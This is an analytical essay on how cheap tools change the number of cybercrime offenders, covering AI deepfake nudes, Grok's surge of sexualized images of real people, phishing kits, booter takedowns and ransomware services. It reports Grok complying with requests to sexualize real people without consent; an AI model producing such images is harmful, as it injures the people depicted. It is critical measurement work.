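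The earlier drops in the skill barrier also look smaller if N includes people who get somebody else to make the image. One section of 4chan, an anonymous message board, consists largely of users asking others for fake sexual pictures. Volunteers there used to make them with Photoshop and increasingly use AI. A person with no skill could therefore get a fake long before nudify apps existed, if somebody agreed to make it.

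Skill still matters. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from the second half of 2025. They linked members who teach others to 56.3 percent of the cases in which a newcomer started making images. That percentage probably rests on a small minority of participants, because people with usernames wrote only about 4 percent of the 4chan comments and the other commenters can't be tracked between posts. Some of the newcomers might also have managed without help. Still, the finding fits Hughes and colleagues' description of hackers, who also learn largely from each other.

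### Models, downloads and targets

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) searched two public repositories and found almost 35,000 image generators customized to reproduce identifiable people. These had been downloaded just under 15 million times since November 2022. Of the roughly 2,000 examined in detail, 96 percent depicted women. Not all of these models are for sexual images. The main repository banned sexual images of real people, so the study looked for words in tags and descriptions that hinted at this use, and found that many creators intended it.

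These figures are better evidence of how low the barrier is than of how many people have crossed it. The 15 million downloads could have come from 3 million users who downloaded an average of five models each, or from 300,000 who averaged fifty. Each download may have led to no images or to thousands. Uploads accelerated after a new family of generators came out in August 2024, as one would expect if better tools bring in more people. But the researchers could count only models that were still online. Older models have had more time to disappear, so the growth may look steeper than it was.

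A change in victims could be another sign of new offenders. A skilled hobbyist may target a film star, while someone who has just discovered an app may target a classmate. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos from 4chan's request section over 41 days in early 2026. They classed 55.8 percent of the targets as non-celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier studies. They attribute the shift partly to the falling technical barrier.

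That comparison is weaker than it looks because MrDeepfakes, a forum and video site at the centre of much of the earlier research, allowed only celebrities as targets, while 4chan's request section has no such rule. An unknown part of the difference, perhaps most of it, comes from studying a different site. A sample from the same section of 4chan in 2019 would be a much better baseline. The finding that private individuals make up a large share of targets on 4chan is more secure, even though the automatic celebrity classifier was right only 88 percent of the time. Production was fairly concentrated, with one person making 780 of the items, or about 3 percent.

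### Grok's launch

Outsiders could count Grok's images because it posted them publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted them using data from an analytics company. On December 31, 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, a 14-fold rise.

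To find out how many were sexual, Conger and colleagues used AI models to classify 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 percent, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, took a random sample of 20,000 images from December 29 to January 8. Using AI-assisted analysis, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That proportion of an estimated 4.6 million images is about 3 million.

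With a sample that large, chance could shift the estimate by only about 1 percent in either direction. The definition matters far more, because the center counted men and children as well as women, and anybody in underwear or swimwear. The center also didn't report how many of the images were made without the consent of the people in them, as Space Daily notes, so 3 million is not a count of offences. The center's estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children rests on 101 images in the sample, so chance alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

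Neither group classified any images from before December 29, so the size of the rise in sexual images is uncertain. The smallest possible increase, to 1.8 million, is nearly sixfold, which assumes that all 311,762 earlier images were sexualized pictures of women. If 41 percent of them were, the increase was 14-fold, and if 10 percent were, it was 58-fold.

An easy tool and Musk's publicity for it each seem to have had a large effect on output, much as the Kia videos combined a method with a motive. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* dates the launch of the editing feature to December 29, two days before Musk's posts. Subtracting the newspaper's nine-day total from the center's eleven-day total leaves between 120,000 and 220,000 images for those two days. On that basis, daily output rose two- to ninefold at the launch and another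 four- to eightfold after the posts. This calculation is rough because it assumes that both groups counted in the same way and that the surge after December 31 wouldn't have happened anyway as word spread.

Either way, the total only covers images on one website. A few hundred thousand curious users could have produced the same total as a few thousand prolific ones. People who switched from a nudify site to Grok also raised the count without raising the true number of images, because their earlier images had been private. In the identity, the recording rate for their images rose from almost zero to almost one. Grok's launch therefore allows a before-and-after estimate of public images on X, but not of offences or offenders.

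### Grok's restrictions

X limited Grok's image generation to paying users on January 8 or 9, depending on the source. On January 14 it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues report that the first limit significantly reduced the number of images, and that after the second, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced one-piece swimsuits. Neither limit applied to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private, so the drop in images on X could mean either that offending fell or that it moved there.

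Fontana and colleagues looked for intimate images of real people made by Grok that remained on X between February 19 and March 27, 2026. They sampled about 2 million public conversations with Grok, of which 51,477 included an image it had made, and they could still retrieve the images for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases in which a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. One of the researchers reviewed every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the 50,041 conversations. Excluding 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person pictured lowers the share to 2.94 percent.

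The sexual share of Grok's public images probably fell a lot from January's 41 or 65 percent, though nobody can say by how much. The later figure of 3 percent isn't enough to conclude that the restrictions nearly solved the problem. Fontana and colleagues warn that their data can't show a trend, since all of it comes from after the restrictions. Their definition is also stricter, because it requires an explicit request as well as a sexualized image. But if the true share had stayed the same, about 93 percent of the images that Conger and colleagues classed as sexualized would have to fall outside that definition, which is hard to believe when so many users were asking Grok to undress people. Counting every conversation with missing pictures as a case would still raise the later share to less than 6 percent.

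It is less clear whether the restrictions caused the fall. X acted at the height of an international outcry, after several days of record traffic, and some of the novelty would have worn off anyway. The restrictions also did not bring back a skill barrier. The first made users pay, which can tie a request to a real name, and the second made the tool refuse requests.

The same sample gives some evidence on N and f. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4 percent of everyone in the sample who had asked Grok for an image. Most of the 839 appeared only once, but 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56 percent of cases, and nine people accounted for 20 percent. A few people can therefore commit a large share of offences even when the offence takes no skill. However, the paywall may have kept casual users out. If so, requests in January were less concentrated among a few users.

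Chao's formula roughly estimates how many people the sample missed. Of the 839 users, 669 appeared once and no more than 170 appeared exactly twice, which puts the total at about 2,150 or more. That estimate could be too high if many people made only one request. It could also be too low, because the researchers collected conversations in batches of about twenty and may have caught one person's burst of requests together. X's logs would give a much better answer, and some of that information might come out in the lawsuits that Virginia and Oregon filed in November 2026.

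### Asking victims and makers

Now that making these images takes almost no skill, the main limit on N is how many people want to make them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research, including a 2024 ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues, in which respondents overwhelmingly condemned making and sharing the images, though some were more lenient about looking at them. But a small minority of a large population is still a lot of people, and surveys are one of the few ways to find out how large that minority is.

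Thorn has surveyed young people about this several times, including 1,040 children aged 9 to 17 in November 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More than 1 in 10 students say they know of peers* (2024), and later 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for its report on deepfake nudes. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that studies children's use of media, published a survey of teenagers in July 2026. Its full report also cites the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group that asked high school students in 2025 what they had heard at school.

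| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Thorn, 2023, ages 9–17 | Friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children | 11% |
| Thorn, published 2025, ages 13–20 | Knowing someone who, as a minor, had made or passed on deepfake nudes of minors | 12% |
| Same survey | Someone had made a deepfake nude of them | 6% |
| Same survey | Having made a deepfake nude of someone else | 2% |
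| Center for Democracy and Technology, 2025 | Hearing of sexual deepfakes of someone connected with their school | 12% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026, teenagers | Having seen AI-made sexual material of themselves or someone they know | Almost 25% |

None of these surveys shows a rise across years using constant wording. Thorn's figures of 11 and 12 percent do not show that the rate stayed flat, because the ages differ and the later question includes people who only passed images on. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), an annual survey that covered 1,003 minors in late 2025, reports that 34 percent of teenagers had had an online sexual interaction under its earlier definition. The figure is 45 percent under a wider definition that adds deepfake nudes, sexual extortion and sharing one's own nudes, among other things. The 11-point difference comes from the change in definition,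 and the summary gives no separate rate for deepfakes, so this survey doesn't help much.

Comparisons between organisations are no more reliable. In Thorn's 2025 report, 10 percent of teenagers personally knew a victim. Common Sense Media's figure of almost 25 percent, from little more than a year later, is for those who had seen an image of themselves or someone they knew. The questions and samples differ, so the two figures don't show a doubling. Other figures would show a slight fall, if the questions were close enough to compare. Hawkins and colleagues quote an earlier figure of 15 percent for high school students who had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and Common Sense Media quotes 12 percent for 2025.

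Questions about other people are also a poor guide to the number of offenders, because one notorious incident can lead a whole school to answer yes. If one child in a thousand made such images, and every child knew 120 others well enough to hear about it, about 11 percent of children would know someone who makes them, the same share as in Thorn's first survey.

The 2 percent who admitted making an image are more relevant to N, but they are only 24 people. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 percent for the true share, and a few joke answers could account for a good part of the 2 percent. Thorn calls the results on makers directional. They suggest that access was easy, since 70 percent of the 24 had downloaded an app from their device's app store. Some also named ordinary editing software, so not all of them needed AI to make an image. And 27 percent had never shown the image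 to anyone, so their victims could hardly have reported it in a survey.

Repeating the same question every year, word for word, about making images would be more useful than adding another question about classmates. Even then, a sample of 1,000 would usually detect a rise from 2 to 4 percent but would often miss a rise from 2 to 3 percent. Police data on suspects, such as South Korea's, are more useful for learning who makes the images, and NCMEC's reports can't settle the matter because their label is ambiguous.

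### Closing the largest forum

MrDeepfakes opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum, and became one of the best-known places to share deepfake videos. It shut down at the start of May 2025, after a service provider withdrew. On April 28, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The president had already said he would sign it.

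Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the vote and the closure as a single event and looked for its effects on three other sites. They named only 4chan, to avoid advertising the others. For each site, they used synthetic control to predict weekly activity in the sections for fake sexual images from activity in the site's other pornographic sections. They then compared the prediction with actual activity over the next 23 weeks. Their data run from November 2024 to September 2025.

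| Section | Weekly measure | Average difference from prediction | Rank in the test for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 |
| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 |
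| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 |
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 |

As a share of each section's average over the study, the extra posts come to about half on Website A, a third on 4chan and a ninth in Website B's AI-generated section. No section for fakes shows a clear, lasting fall. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity between sites without suppressing it.

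There is good evidence that activity didn't fall on these sites, but much weaker evidence that it moved there. Posts on Website A began to exceed the prediction in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote and seven before MrDeepfakes closed, so the closure didn't start the rise. The researchers suggest that users anticipated the law, or that a British deadline of March 16 for websites to assess illegal content contributed. When they reran the analysis from that date, the gap was about the same, at 762.7 posts and 102.7 contributors a week, so the method can't distinguish between these explanations.

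Better tools could have started the increase. The comparison sections contain mostly real photographs and videos, so a new image generator would increase activity in the fakes section without affecting the others. Researchers using synthetic control would then attribute the increase to whatever event they had chosen. To rule this out, they would need a comparison group that uses the same generators but is unaffected by the law, such as people making AI pornography of fictional characters.

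Website B's result has a different weakness because it depends on how users tag their posts. The "AI-generated" tag was fairly new, so its use may have been growing anyway, and it can also be applied to pictures of people who don't exist. The "Fakes" tag, for images altered to look like somebody else, is closer to the offence and shows no clear change. Posts tagged "Celebrities" fell by 64.8 a week, although that could be chance. If the new law made users wary of that tag, some of the 102.7 extra "AI-generated" posts may be material that they would previously have tagged "Celebrities".

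An incident took all of 4chan offline from April 14 to 25, so the site's recovery overlaps with the supposed effect of the law. Ranking first among only ten sections is also weak evidence. The section is still the right one to study, since 86.1 percent of 1,000 sampled opening posts asked for a fake sexual image of a real person.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro didn't follow individual users between sites, but the size of MrDeepfakes allows a rough check on displacement. Earlier researchers counted 48,734 posts there by 1,880 contributors over about seven years, or about 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many posts a week. It also gained about 2,600 newly active contributors over the 23 weeks, more than had ever posted on MrDeepfakes. Some of these may have been counted twice, because "newly active" means only that someone hadn't posted for two months. Others may have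 watched videos on MrDeepfakes without posting any. Still, former MrDeepfakes contributors can't easily account for the whole increase, so part of it was probably growth that would have happened anyway, or people new to posting.

The closure has a more basic limitation as a test of the skill barrier, because it removed a place to publish and learn but left the generators on people's computers and the nudify sites open. The law punishes publishing an image but not making one, and the researchers saw no sign that the three sites were taking material down. Continued offending would therefore show little about what would happen if the tools became hard to get.

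A more direct test began in December 2026, when the European Union's ban on AI nudification tools took effect, as Vergnolle reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Researchers could compare use of these tools inside and outside the EU before and after that date, ideally alongside victim surveys with unchanged wording. They would have to account for people who disguise their location and people who downloaded a generator before the ban and can still use it.

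## Phishing kits and rented denial-of-service attacks

A person who makes fake sexual images can run the image generator on their own computer, so police can't remove it by closing a website. Phishers and people who pay for denial-of-service attacks more often depend on a seller, and police can seize the seller's service and customer records. Researchers can also use network sensors to count one common type of denial-of-service attack, including attacks that no one reports.

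### What a kit replaces and what it leaves

In *Catching Phishers By Their Bait*, Bijmans, Booij and colleagues (2021) divide a phishing campaign into five steps. The phisher gets a kit, registers a domain name, rents server space, obtains the certificate that puts a padlock in the browser's address bar, and sends out the phishing messages. The kit's supplier often explains the other four steps in great detail. One seller on the messaging app Telegram charged €75 a week for pages imitating several Dutch banks. Other kits were free because somebody had leaked them to frustrate the seller.

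A subscription service does more of the work for the phisher. *International investigation disrupts phishing-as-a-service platform LabHost*, a copy of a press release from the EU police agency Europol, lists what LabHost's customers got for an average of $249 a month: kits, hosting, an overview of each campaign, and a way to interact with victims while they were on the page. Live interaction lets the phisher ask the victim for a one-time security code and use it before it expires. LabHost's administrators also gave technical support on Telegram, according to *Phishers caught on the hook*, published by Estonia's information system authority (RIA).

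The phisher still has to find people who will fall for the page and turn what they type into money. *Sunrise to Sunset*, a study of phishing attacks from start to finish, cites earlier research in which 5 to 8 percent of recipients clicked on a mass phishing message and 9 percent of targeted users gave up their details. If the 9 percent refers to people who clicked, 10,000 messages would produce 500 to 800 visits and 45 to 72 sets of details. Turning stolen details into money can be laborious, as in a Dutch "cut the card" scheme, described by the security company Group-IB, that required work offline as well as online. Phishers also can't trust their suppliers, since some kits secretly send the kit's author a copy of the stolen details.

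### Sites, kits, campaigns and operators

Figures on phishing can count four different things, and three of them can rise a lot without any new offenders.

| Count | One unit | How it can rise without new offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | A counterfeit page at its own address | Defenders remove sites faster, so phishers replace them more often |
| Kits | A distinct package of code | Somebody edits a few files in an old kit |
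| Campaigns | A set of sites and messages that somebody runs together | An existing phisher starts another one |
| Operators | A person or group running campaigns | Only by mistake, for instance if researchers count one person's accounts separately |

Bijmans and colleagues measured how many phishing sites a few kits can produce. They collected 70 Dutch kits from 10 families of similar code. Between September 2020 and January 2021, they watched the public log of new certificates for suspicious names, visited the sites, and checked each one for traces of a known kit. They found 1,363 phishing sites, almost 89 percent of which used a single family, uAdmin. The method could easily miss sites built from scratch, so this figure probably overstates uAdmin's share of all Dutch phishing.

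Half of the sites whose lifetimes the team could measure were gone within 24 hours, and on an average day 31 were online. The 1,363 sites could therefore have come from 31 phishers who each kept one site running and replaced it whenever it disappeared, or from 1,363 people who each tried phishing once.

The pattern also appears in a much larger international sample. In *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities*, Nahapetyan, Khare and colleagues (2025) grouped 434,050 pages into 11,377 clusters by the browser functions that their code used. Pages from the same kit were nearly identical by this measure and had little in common with pages from other kits. Some phishers had left the kit on the server, so the team could identify the kit behind 4,562 pages. One kit imitating the bank Wells Fargo accounted for 1,073 of these. This set excludes kits found at only one address, so it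 exaggerates how often phishers reuse a typical kit.

Estimating the number of offenders from the number of kits is harder, but most kits contain a clue in the account that receives the stolen details. Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, found 353 Telegram bots and 456 email accounts in 1,300 kits, or one account for every 1.6 kits. The 22 kits imitating Bank of America had 13 accounts, or one for every 1.7 kits. An earlier study they cite linked 643 kits to more than 470 attackers, an average of at most 1.4 kits each.

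These ratios are surprisingly close to one, but the studies count every modified copy as a separate kit. The number of copies found in use may therefore be a fair guide to the number of operators, but the number of kit families or sites is a poor one. Even counting copies can mislead, because a phisher can create hundreds of Telegram bots at almost no cost.

Deciding whether similar sites belong to one campaign also takes judgement. *A Case Study of a Phishing Cluster Targeting German Universities* (2026) found the same odd value in a hidden field on many pages, along with a distinctive file name, and neither appeared in any kit the researchers could find. They think this points to one coordinated group, though they can't rule out that several people privately share a kit. Victim counts don't show how many operators there are either. Phishers behind the campaigns in *The Anatomy of Deception*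 (2023) accidentally left their records open, and these contained 24,923 victim IP addresses.

### How many people used LabHost?

A seized service should give a more direct count of operators. LabHost appeared in late 2021, and police shut it down in April 2024. The Record's *Phishing-as-a-service platform LabHost shut down in global operation* gives Europol's figure of 10,000 users. The Metropolitan Police's *Law enforcement infiltrates fraud platform used by thousands of criminals worldwide* reports 2,000 users who were registered and paying a monthly fee by the beginning of 2024. *LabHost takedown*, by Trend Micro, a security company that helped with the operation, also gives just over 2,000.

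LabHost's income helps to reconcile these numbers. The Metropolitan Police put it at $1,173,000 over the service's existence, enough for about 4,700 months of subscription at the average monthly fee of $249. That is a plausible average of just over two months each for 2,000 people, but less than half a month each for 10,000, so most of the 10,000 probably never paid.

Even the 2,000 users can't all have subscribed at the same time for long, because one month's fees from all of them would have been $498,000, more than 40 percent of LabHost's total earnings. The 4,700 monthly subscriptions, spread over about 28 months, average roughly 170 paying customers at a time. The police may not have traced every payment, and customers may have paid less than the average list price. But at half that price, the average would still be only about 340 customers, which is small for a service that Europol called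 one of the largest in the world.

The share of customers who phished is less certain. If using the pages required a subscription, no more than about a fifth of the 10,000 could have done so. The Metropolitan Police sent messages to 800 users, saying it knew how much they had paid and how many sites they had accessed. That is 40 percent of the paying customers, but the police may have chosen people they could contact rather than everyone who was active. LabHost's records presumably show who created each site and who received stolen details. Publishing the number of accounts that did either would remove most of the uncertainty about how many customers phished.

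The police counted more than 40,000 phishing sites, an average of 20 per paying customer, and RIA gives a later total of at least 66,000, or 33 each. Finextra's *Police bust cybercrime phishing subscription network* reports 480,000 stolen card numbers, or 240 per paying customer, and just under 70,000 victims in the UK alone. A few heavy users could account for most of these totals.

Arrests are almost useless for estimating the number of operators. Police around the world arrested 37 people, equivalent to less than 2 percent of LabHost's paying customers. ABC News' *Five Australians among 37 arrested over global phishing scam following international investigation* (2024) reports that only two of the five Australians were alleged LabHost users and that police arrested the other three on drug offences.

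### Phishing after the seizures

Phishing remained common after LabHost closed. Nahapetyan and colleagues report that the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted about 900,000 phishing attacks from July to September 2024. This count can't show whether the seizure worked, because every LabHost customer could have stopped phishing without visibly changing the world total. Over its lifetime, LabHost hosted perhaps 4,000 to 7,000 new sites a quarter, less than 1 percent of 900,000. Even if customers had created all of LabHost's sites in its final year, its share would have been below 2 percent.

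A narrower comparison would be more informative. LabHost's pages mostly imitated organisations in Canada, the US and the UK, so researchers could compare phishing against Canadian banks with phishing against Dutch banks, for example, before and after April 2024. They would need several months of data from each period, because phishers who lost their pages could have rented others within days.

Customers keep their copies of a phishing kit after its supplier is removed. In February 2021 Ukrainian authorities reported that they had arrested the developer of the uAdmin kit. Group-IB later traced a network of more than 750 phishing domains that first appeared in March 2021 and used different versions of uAdmin. Seizing LabHost, a subscription service, at least took away its customers' hosting and control panel.

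None of these measurements can show whether AI-written messages have changed phishing. They record counterfeit sites, and as Bijmans and colleagues point out, someone who analyses sites doesn't know what the messages leading to them said. Suppose better writing doubled the share of recipients who click from 5 to 10 percent. The same phishers would collect twice as many passwords from the same number of messages, so harm would rise, but N and every count in the table above would stay the same.

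Phishing from further away would be one possible sign of new operators. Bijmans and colleagues found that phishers installed their kits mostly during the Dutch day and hardly ever in the middle of the night, and that most of the manuals were in Dutch. This suggests that many of the phishers lived in the Netherlands. If AI translation has since let foreigners into this market, more installations should now happen outside the Dutch day. Repeating the 2020 measurement would be an easy way to check, although it would not easily distinguish Dutch phishers from others in Europe.

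### Counting attacks with sensors

Booters, which knock a target offline for a fee, are a better test than phishing kits of what happens when a tool becomes unavailable. A month of attacks typically costs $10 to $20, and the customer needs no technical skill. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, found that customers use booters almost entirely to disrupt opponents in online games. Because these customers don't have to turn stolen data into money, the skill barrier should matter more than in phishing.

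Many booters use reflection. The booter sends a small request to a badly configured machine and forges the return address, so the machine sends a much larger reply to the victim. Researchers set up sensors that look like such machines and record the victim's address when a booter tries to use them.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of these records. The team compared the sensors' data with logs from Webstresser, then the largest booter, and found that the sensors had recorded 97 percent of the attacks that used three common protocols but only 33 percent of all attacks. A change in attackers' methods could therefore distort the trend.

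The researchers fitted a negative binomial model, which suits counts that vary more from week to week than purely random events would. They limited it to June 2016 to April 2019, when growth was fairly steady. In simplified form it is:

**log(expected weekly attacks) = constant + trend + month + Easter + intervention**

The terms for months and Easter are there because attacks rise in the school holidays. The trend was 0.010, or growth of about 1 percent a week. An intervention term of −0.393 means that attacks were e^(−0.393), or 67.5 percent, of the expected number, a fall of about 32 percent. The model contains five such falls. Multiplying each by its length gives the number of attacks that didn't happen, measured in weeks of expected volume:

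| Event | Change in attacks | Length | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 weeks |
| A British court sentences a teenager over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 weeks |
| A US court sentences an author of the attack software Mirai, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
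| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 weeks |

Collier and colleagues conclude that closing many sites or sales channels at once works best, that taking down one booter has a brief effect, and that court cases have no consistent effect. The Mirai case doesn't fit the last conclusion well, because the total fall in attacks was as large as after the FBI's operation. The researchers discount this case because the effect varied a lot between countries and other events may have disrupted the market at the time. That is reasonable, but the same caution should apply to the takedowns. For example, the 13 weeks after HackForums closed its booter section include an international operation in December 2016, when police arrested 34 people and interviewed and cautioned 101 suspects.

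How the team chose the interventions also makes the results look stronger than they are. They first found periods when attacks dropped well below the model's prediction, then looked for events that might explain the drops. Their timeline has 12 dated events in about 150 weeks. If the events were evenly scattered, about one random dip in seven would begin within two weeks after an event. One of the five matches could therefore easily be a coincidence, though it is very unlikely that all five are.

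The effects also differed by country. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on targets in the US fell by 24 percent, but attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146 percent, presumably as revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

### Warning adverts

The study's most interesting evidence on new offenders comes from an advertising campaign. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid for Google adverts warning young people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared the growth in attacks on British and American targets, indexing each series to 100 in June 2016. They assumed that most gamers attack people in their own country.

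| Slope of the trend | 2017 | During the adverts |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| US | 5.3 | 6.8 |

Growth in Britain stopped throughout the campaign and resumed a couple of months after it ended. The researchers infer that the earlier growth had come from new users, because someone searching for a booter probably doesn't have one yet. If they are right, this is rare evidence that N had been rising, not just f.

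That inference is plausible but uncertain. Existing customers also search when their usual booter stops working. The adverts started within days of a British teenager's sentencing in the vDOS case, and the Webstresser takedown came in the middle of the campaign, so the adverts weren't the only change. If the adverts had kept out all newcomers, attacks should have declined as older customers lost interest. Flat attack numbers suggest that newcomers were still arriving, but only fast enough to replace those who left. Similar adverts later had mixed short-term results in other European countries.

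### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those operating, in the largest such operation up to then. In May 2023, police seized the domains of 11 booters, nine of which had reopened after the first seizure. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects using two sensor networks (Hopscotch and AmpPot), alerts from customers of the security company Netscout, and the attack counters that booters display on their websites.

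The table shows approximate weekly counts before and after the December seizures. It also gives the terms in the researchers' models as percentages, and includes the same weeks of the previous year, when there was no takedown. UDP attacks are the type most closely associated with booters, while TCP attacks often come from other sources. An asterisk marks a change that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

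| Source | Weekly attacks | Modelled change, December 2022 | 95% interval | Modelled change, Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (UDP) | 45,000 → 25,000 | −39% | −62% to −3% | −37% |
| AmpPot (UDP) | 80,000 → 40,000 | −43% | −63% to −13% | +24%* |
| Netscout (UDP) | 100,000 → 70,000 | −16% | −26% to −4% | −18% |
| Netscout (TCP) | 300,000 → 240,000 | −1%* | −8% to +6% | −20% |
| Booters' own counters | 55 million → 45 million | −13% | −20% to −5% | −9%* |

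The booters' counters show over a hundred times as many attacks as Netscout does, so they are no guide to the actual number. They may still reflect changes in that number fairly well, provided that the operators exaggerate by the same factor every week.

Vu and colleagues estimate that the takedown reduced attacks by 20 to 40 percent for about six weeks at most. All four sources show a significant fall in December 2022, at least in the attacks typical of booters, but the Christmas timing makes it hard to attribute that fall to the takedown. In the Hopscotch data and Netscout's UDP data, attacks fell by almost exactly as much at Christmas 2021, when police hadn't seized anything. Only AmpPot shows a much larger fall in the year of the takedown. The researchers accept that declines around Christmas are common and treat their estimate as an upper bound, which seems right.

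The older study may have the same problem. In each of the three years its model covers, the second half of December is within a period that the model attributes to an intervention, so the model has no baseline for a normal Christmas. This could explain all of the three-week fall after the vDOS sentencing, but it can't explain falls that lasted 10 or 13 weeks.

Of the 48 booters that the FBI seized in December, 25 returned, usually under a very similar name, and half of those were back within 19 hours. The other 23 never returned, and at least one operator started looking for freelance programming work. The booters that returned had trouble getting their customers back. The seized domains had attracted a total of 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, and their replacements settled at around 5,000. All 11 booters seized in May returned, typically in under two days.

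None of the sources shows a significant fall after the May seizures. This means little for the two sensor networks, whose margins of error are so wide that even a fall of a quarter would have been hard to detect. Netscout's UDP figures rule out a fall of more than about 10 percent, and the booters' counters rule out more than about 9 percent. Police had seized far fewer sites this time, and the owners were better prepared. The timing may also be relevant, since these seizures did not coincide with Christmas.

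### Does supply limit the number of offenders?

The recovery after six weeks is much more likely to mean that customers soon found another booter than that they didn't need one. Vu and colleagues recorded visits to the seized sites from 653,107 IP addresses. Only about 2 percent of visits came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. People who don't take simple precautions probably can't build their own attack tools. A quarter of the addresses had visited more than one of the seized sites, so many customers already knew of other booters. The two largest booters, with more than half of all self-reported attacks, had survived both waves, and small new ones soon opened.

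For most customers, then, the takedowns made a working booter harder to find for a few weeks but didn't bring back the skill barrier. If the seized booters had carried out 40 percent of all attacks and none of their customers had gone elsewhere, the total would have fallen by 40 percent. A fall of 20 percent would therefore mean that half of this activity had moved almost immediately. By February, the rest had returned or new customers had replaced it. Because the sensors don't identify attackers, they can't show which happened.

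This makes the takedowns weak evidence about how many people would attack if no booters existed. Because some booters were always available, the sensors would have shown a six-week dip even if only a small fraction of today's attackers would attack without them. The recovery does show that the number of sellers wasn't limiting the number of offenders, since closing half the sellers would otherwise have kept attacks low for longer.

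Because supply is so easy to replace, N depends mainly on how many people want to attack somebody and think they can do so safely. Police can influence how safe people think it is, and there are signs that they have. In 2019, HackForums users commonly wrote that booters were legal or that the police didn't care. By 2023, far fewer were writing this, and more were worried about arrest. Attacks had nevertheless recovered, perhaps because most customers no longer come from such forums.

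## Ransomware sold as a service

An affiliate who joins a ransomware service still has to break into a company and get it to pay, whereas a booter's customer only has to pay and click a button. Ransomware therefore shows how far a rented tool lowers the skill barrier when the tool does only part of the job.

### Who does what

Developers write the software. They typically also run the leak site, where the group names victims and publishes their data, and host the chats in which victims negotiate. Some affiliates buy access to a company's network from initial access brokers, who break into networks and sell the logins. Affiliates often handle negotiations themselves, though some groups have a separate negotiator.

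Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025), in *Inside LockBit*, examined data that a hacker leaked from LockBit, the most widely used ransomware in 2022. They traced ransoms through the public record of Bitcoin payments. In the 16 cases where they could see the split, 19 to 20 percent of the ransom went to an address the LockBit group kept, and the rest presumably went to the affiliate.

Other groups have been more like ordinary employers. *Money Over Morals* (2023) analyses leaked messages from the Conti group, which paid salaries. It finds 463 aliases in the messages and traces $22 million of wages and about $104 million of income. Ransoms are only the probable source of most of that income.

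The developers' software handles only one step, near the end of an attack. Before that, as Castaño and colleagues describe, the affiliate has to break into the network, gain administrator rights, switch off security software, spread through the network and copy the valuable data. Free tools help with much of this. LockBit's affiliates followed a fairly standard sequence when negotiating, which a newcomer could presumably copy. Working out what a victim can afford takes more judgement, and some affiliates read the victim's insurance policy and bank statements first.

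The average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to the security firm Darkweb IQ, quoted in Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). Darkweb IQ attributes the drop to automation, AI-assisted tools and a glut of stolen passwords. Much of the cheap access is of limited use, and access that gives control of a whole company network still costs far more. A beginner can therefore afford access to a victim, but probably only the kind that takes skill to exploit.

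Offenders with large budgets can also use money in place of skill. The Cl0p group's 2021 campaign relied on a previously unknown software flaw that reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars, according to Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026). Coveware, which helps victims respond to attacks, estimates that nearly a quarter of the campaign's hundred or more victims paid.

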